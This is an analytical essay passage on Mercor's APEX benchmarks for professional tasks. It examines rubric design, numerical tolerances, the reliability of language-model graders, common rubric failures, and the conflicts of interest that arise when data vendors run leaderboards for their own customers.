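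The experts listed the most common tasks in their jobs, and Mercor used these lists to guide the choice of prompts. In a published legal example, the client is a musician's surviving spouse and sole heir, and the model has to write a memorandum from eight source documents. Reviewers, who were promoted from the strongest contributors, could approve a prompt, reject it or ask for changes. The contributor wrote the rubric only after the prompt was approved, and the rubric then had its own review. Contributors started 300 prompts, and reviewers approved 200.

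The rubric for the musician's estate task has 22 pass-or-fail criteria. One requires the memorandum to have no more than 1,500 words, and another requires it to conclude that the musician was the first owner of the copyright in the recordings. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such criteria "atomic". The score is the percentage of criteria passed, so a memorandum that passes 16 of the 22 gets 73%.

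Numbers need more care, because two competent analysts who round at different steps will get slightly different results. Mercor later published an investment-banking example whose criteria include numerical tolerances. A simpler, invented valuation shows how tolerances become a score. Here the model values a business slightly too high and carries the difference through its later steps:

| Criterion | Accepted range | Model's figure | Verdict |
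|---|---|---|---|
| The business is worth $840 million, within 1% | $831.6 to $848.4 million | $846 million | Pass |
| Debt minus cash is $120 million | Exact figure only | $120 million | Pass |
| The shares are worth $720 million, within 1% | $712.8 to $727.2 million | $726 million | Pass |
| Each share is worth $14.40, within $0.10 | $14.30 to $14.50 | $14.52 | Fail |

The model scores 75%. It loses the other 25% for a difference that the rubric allowed in the first row, because ten cents is only 0.7% of the share price. If the model had valued the business at $900 million, it would have failed three criteria for one mistake and scored 25%. So the author has to work out how an acceptable difference carries through the calculation before setting the later tolerances.

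### What the extended version changed

Mercor later doubled the hidden test set to 400 tasks and cut the average number of criteria per task from 29.09 to 14.81. Shorter rubrics may well be better, since a long one can reward a model for mentioning everything. But with fewer criteria, a wrong verdict on one of them moves the score for an average task by 6.8 points instead of 3.4.

A model's answers also vary between attempts. In the first version, each model tried every task three times, and its best and worst scores on a task differed by 11.9 points on average. The extended version uses eight attempts, with an average spread of 9.05 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, the average of eight attempts has a standard error of about 3.2 points on one task (9.05/√8) and well under a point over 400 tasks, so variation between attempts hardly affects a model's overall score.

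The change of grader probably matters more. At first, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 each marked every criterion, and the majority decided. In the extended version, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only grader. It had given the highest scores of the three, 6.1 points above those of the other two, while Sonnet 4's were 5.6 points below. Mercor has since turned on Gemini's reasoning mode, which may have changed this, but scores from the two versions still shouldn't be compared.

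The panel's majority vote matched human verdicts 89% of the time, barely more than the roughly 88% that each member managed alone. If the members' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have matched them about 96% of the time. Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the human verdicts, which no panel can correct.

Graders also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared models from several companies on nine sets of human-labelled answers. One of them, Jev, is a fast program that picks a verdict without writing an explanation. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. Mercor therefore probably lost little accuracy by dropping the panel, but doing so removed the two graders that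 had offset Gemini's lenient grading.

### Checking the grader and the rubric

In January 2026 Mercor released APEX-Agents, which Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, built from 33 simulated offices. Its 480 tasks have only about four criteria each, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. Mercor has published human checks for two of its three graders:

| Benchmark | Grader | Human verdicts compared | Agreement |
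|---|---|---|---|
| APEX, first version | Panel of three models | 5,818 | 89% |
| APEX, extended version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None reported | None reported |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 3 Flash | 747 | 98.5% |

The 89% agreement is quite good. If the people and the panel each passed about 60% of the criteria, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa about 0.77. Agreement was lowest in law, at 84.3%, and highest in consulting, at 94.5%. All the checked answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the check can't show whether the panel graded some developers' models more leniently than others. Nobody reviewed the human verdicts either.

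For APEX-Agents, experts labelled the work of several models without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader wrongly failed 4 of the 212 criteria that the experts considered met, and wrongly passed 7 of the other 535. Many of these criteria are easy to mark because the answer is a single figure, such as a company's price-earnings ratio.

Even so, small errors add up when an agent must meet every criterion. If the grader has a 1.9% chance of wrongly failing each of four criteria, it would fail about 7% of fully correct work, and an agent that really completed 80% of the tasks would score about 74%. The true loss may be smaller, because the grader made no mistakes when Mercor ran it on the experts' own model answers to all 480 tasks. At a 1.9% error rate, it should have made about 37. But agents' work is probably messier and harder to mark than the experts' answers.

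Agreement between a grader and an expert shows only that they read the rubric the same way. To test the rubrics themselves, Mercor had experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks do 96 of them from scratch. They found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or other details in 10% of these tasks. Mercor applied the fixes across the dataset but did not test the other 384 tasks in this way.

Mercor has also compared people's scores with models'. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on four simplified tasks from APEX-Accounting, a newer benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The perfect scores show that it is possible to satisfy these rubrics. The low human average may mean that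 the work is hard, or that the rubrics included requirements that were unclear from the instructions. To find out which, someone would have to read the criteria that the accountants failed.

### How rubrics fail

Snorkel AI, another data vendor, has produced a list of rubric failures called RIFT. As Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, explain, three experts wrote criticisms of real rubrics, and a model helped to group these into types. The final list, which draws on 85 rubrics, has nine failures. The examples here are for the tenant's question about the deposit:

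| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The answer is clear and professional" |
| No way to verify | "The deadline is correct", without saying what it is |
| Bundled requirements | One mark for giving the deadline, citing the law and being polite |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the deadline at all |
| Rigidity | The answer must cite the law by section number |
| Redundancy | One mark for explaining fair wear, and another for saying that faded paint is fair wear |
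| Easy to game | A mark for every legal source named, relevant or not |
| Wrong aim | Marks for explaining how the landlord can keep the money |
| Wrong weights | Five marks for headings and one for the deadline |

Missing criteria are hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a client who asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax exemption, but did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she had not asked about. If the rubric writer doesn't think of that deadline either, the incomplete answer gets full marks.

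The rubrics in the first version of APEX also could not subtract marks, unlike HealthBench's, so a legal memorandum could get full marks while citing a court case that does not exist. Fennelly and colleagues acknowledge this. They also worried that models might gain marks by writing at enormous length, but they found almost no relation between length and score. However, five answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash were between about 155,000 and 822,000 characters long, partly because of long runs of blank spaces. If the calculation included these answers, they could have hidden a relation among the ordinary ones.

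Rigid criteria penalise valid alternatives. One criterion in the musician's case requires the memorandum to conclude that the albums were not "works made for hire" and to give a particular reason from the copyright statute. A memorandum that reached the same conclusion by another sound argument would fail that criterion. The strictness is right if there is no other sound argument, but only a reviewer who knows copyright law can tell.

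APEX's legal example also shows the problem of weighting criteria. All 22 count equally, so a memorandum loses the same 4.5 points for naming the wrong first owner of the copyright as for exceeding the word limit. The wrong owner would probably make it fail some later criteria too, though not necessarily.

Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. The "expert panel" that decided which criteria were essential consisted of five characters played by GPT-5.5. This weakens the finding, because the experts who set the weights may have been right. A rubric with few criteria can also appear to have its weights backwards by chance.

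Their experiment with deliberately damaged rubrics is more convincing. They inserted known faults into sound rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical program identified 75% of the faults by comparing each damaged rubric with its original, but a vendor checking a new rubric has no original to compare it with. Mercor gives its experts instant feedback from a model while they write. This may help, but the result suggests that it cannot replace a reviewer who knows the subject.

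### Two graders, one rubric

Vague criteria lead graders to disagree. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each graded research reports by three AI tools, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, against 931 criteria written by AI researchers. The two graders disagreed in 600 of 2,793 cases (21.5%). On criteria about critical analysis, such as whether a report weighed a method's limitations, they disagreed in 143 of 513 cases (27.9%).

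Both percentages measure disagreement between two models. No person graded the reports, so the study can't show which grader was right or how often either would disagree with an expert. The types of criteria are also rough, because the researchers sorted criteria by keyword and one criterion could belong to several types.

Gemini was again the more lenient grader. In 75% of the disagreements, it passed a report that Claude failed. Its average scores exceeded Claude's by 15 points for OpenAI's tool, 12 for Google's and 4 for xAI's. Gemini therefore didn't favour Google's tool over OpenAI's, but these uneven differences changed the gaps between the companies' scores. Both graders ranked Google first, OpenAI second and xAI third, but Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant only when Claude graded. On individual questions, they ranked the three tools in the same order in only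 15 of 65 cases. The choice of grader could also affect the results of the extended version of APEX, where Gemini is the only grader.

*Autorubric* also compared Gemini 3 Flash with teaching assistants who graded a chemistry exam. One criterion gave marks for fully explaining a point and another for partially explaining it. On the second criterion, Gemini's marks matched the teaching assistants' for only 5 of 32 students. Gemini tended to give credit for a partial explanation where they had not, perhaps because a full explanation contains a partial one. If so, Gemini gave credit twice for the same knowledge, and one more sentence in the rubric would have prevented this.

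### Customers on the leaderboard

According to The Information, makers of AI models accounted for 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. That share amounts to roughly $560 million. The APEX rankings include models from three of Mercor's top customers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranks Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 first on a newer version of APEX-Agents, with 75.5%, and four of the top five models are Anthropic's.

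A company that depends on so few buyers has a reason to please them, because a big one can leave quickly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (a report on Mercor's first-half revenue). But Mercor's main customers compete with each other, so favouring one would risk losing the rest.

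Mercor has a clearer interest in tests that every model finds difficult, because a low score in banking is a good argument for buying more expert data. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* makes a similar case on a larger scale, estimating that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. The gap is probably real, but Mercor makes money from filling it. Mercor also chose the 29 benchmarks behind the estimate and limited how many could come from one field, and it acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is.

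Surge AI has much the same conflict of interest with benchmarks such as *DAYJOB*. Scale AI's conflict is stronger, because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025 and Scale helped build Humanity's Last Exam, on which Meta's models compete with those of its rivals. Other customers reportedly withdrew after Meta's purchase. Their concern is understandable, since a vendor's projects can reveal what a developer is training its next model to do.

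None of this is evidence that a vendor has changed a result. Scale built Humanity's Last Exam with others and released it before Meta bought its stake in Scale. Alibaba's corrections to the answer key hardly changed the models' ranking.

Mercor's early results don't suggest crude favouritism either. In the first version of APEX, OpenAI's GPT-5 came first, but second place went to Grok 4, whose maker, xAI, is not among the main customers that The Information names. Anthropic's best model was only 12th of 23. APEX scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with scores on four other benchmarks, which makes large distortions unlikely. But a bonus of two or three points for one company would barely affect the correlation and could still decide first place.

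A benchmark can disadvantage a model unintentionally. Experts writing the tasks for APEX-Agents could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make them harder in response. These three models later scored between 18.3% and 18.4%. Only Gemini 3 Flash (24.0%) and GPT-5.2 (23.0%) scored higher, and neither was in that group. Adjusting tasks in this way may have lowered the three models' scores by several points, much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam disadvantaged the models used in it. It can't explain the whole ranking, since Grok 4 was not in the group either and scored 15.2%.

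Gemini 3 Flash led the benchmark and also graded it. Vidgen and colleagues defend this choice by saying the grader is less able to favour its own work because it sees only the finished work and applies narrow criteria. In the human check, Gemini had wrongly passed its own work on one of 84 criteria. With so few cases, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6%, and Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 was only one point, which was not statistically significant.

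Customers may gain a subtler advantage from the training data they buy. Training a model on rubrics by Mercor's experts teaches it to satisfy the kind of criteria that the same network writes for APEX. The model could then score higher on APEX than its usefulness elsewhere would justify, even if the developer never saw a test question. Outsiders can't measure this effect without knowing which data each developer bought.

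Mercor openly wants developers to improve on APEX. Fennelly and colleagues say their main ambition is for models to score very highly without overfitting to the test. According to 茄子's report, Mercor forecasts that model makers' share of its revenue will fall below a third by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large businesses. This would improve Mercor's incentives, because businesses that choose between models but don't make them want an accurate ranking. However, Mercor made the forecast while it was seeking investors.

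### Hidden tests, released tasks and outside audits

Mercor keeps the main APEX tasks secret so that developers can't train on them. This is sensible but incomplete protection. Mercor has to send the questions to a developer's servers to test a model that runs only there, as Arena does with its visitors' questions, so the developer may receive them, though not the rubrics. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the tasks. FutureHouse and Alibaba could examine Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers were public.

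Mercor has released a sample of APEX cases that are not in the hidden test. Lawyers and bankers can use it to judge whether the tasks are realistic and the criteria fair, but not to estimate the error rate of the hidden test, because Mercor chose the sample and may have picked its better work.

For APEX-Agents, by contrast, Mercor published every task, rubric, file and model answer, along with its testing software. Anyone can now look for bad criteria, but developers can also train on the tasks. The top score has risen from 24.0% in the first version to 75.5% in the newer one. Better models surely account for much of that rise, but it is hard to say how much, because the version changed and developers may have trained on the public tasks.

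An outside firm can also run the tests itself. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the firm's own version, APEX-Agents-AA. Outside testing is a good safeguard against a vendor that misreports scores, but a firm that uses the vendor's rubrics will repeat any mistakes in them.

An audit of the hidden tasks would do more. Mercor could let independent specialists draw 100 of the 400 tasks at random and redo them under a confidentiality agreement. If the specialists found no serious fault, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the tasks had one.

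The same specialists could check whether the grader favours customers. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of unmet criteria for non-customers' models and 13% for customers' models. The specialists would need to label about 1,800 unmet criteria from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. That is about 3,600 verdicts in total, fewer than the 5,818 that Mercor's experts produced to check the first version's panel.
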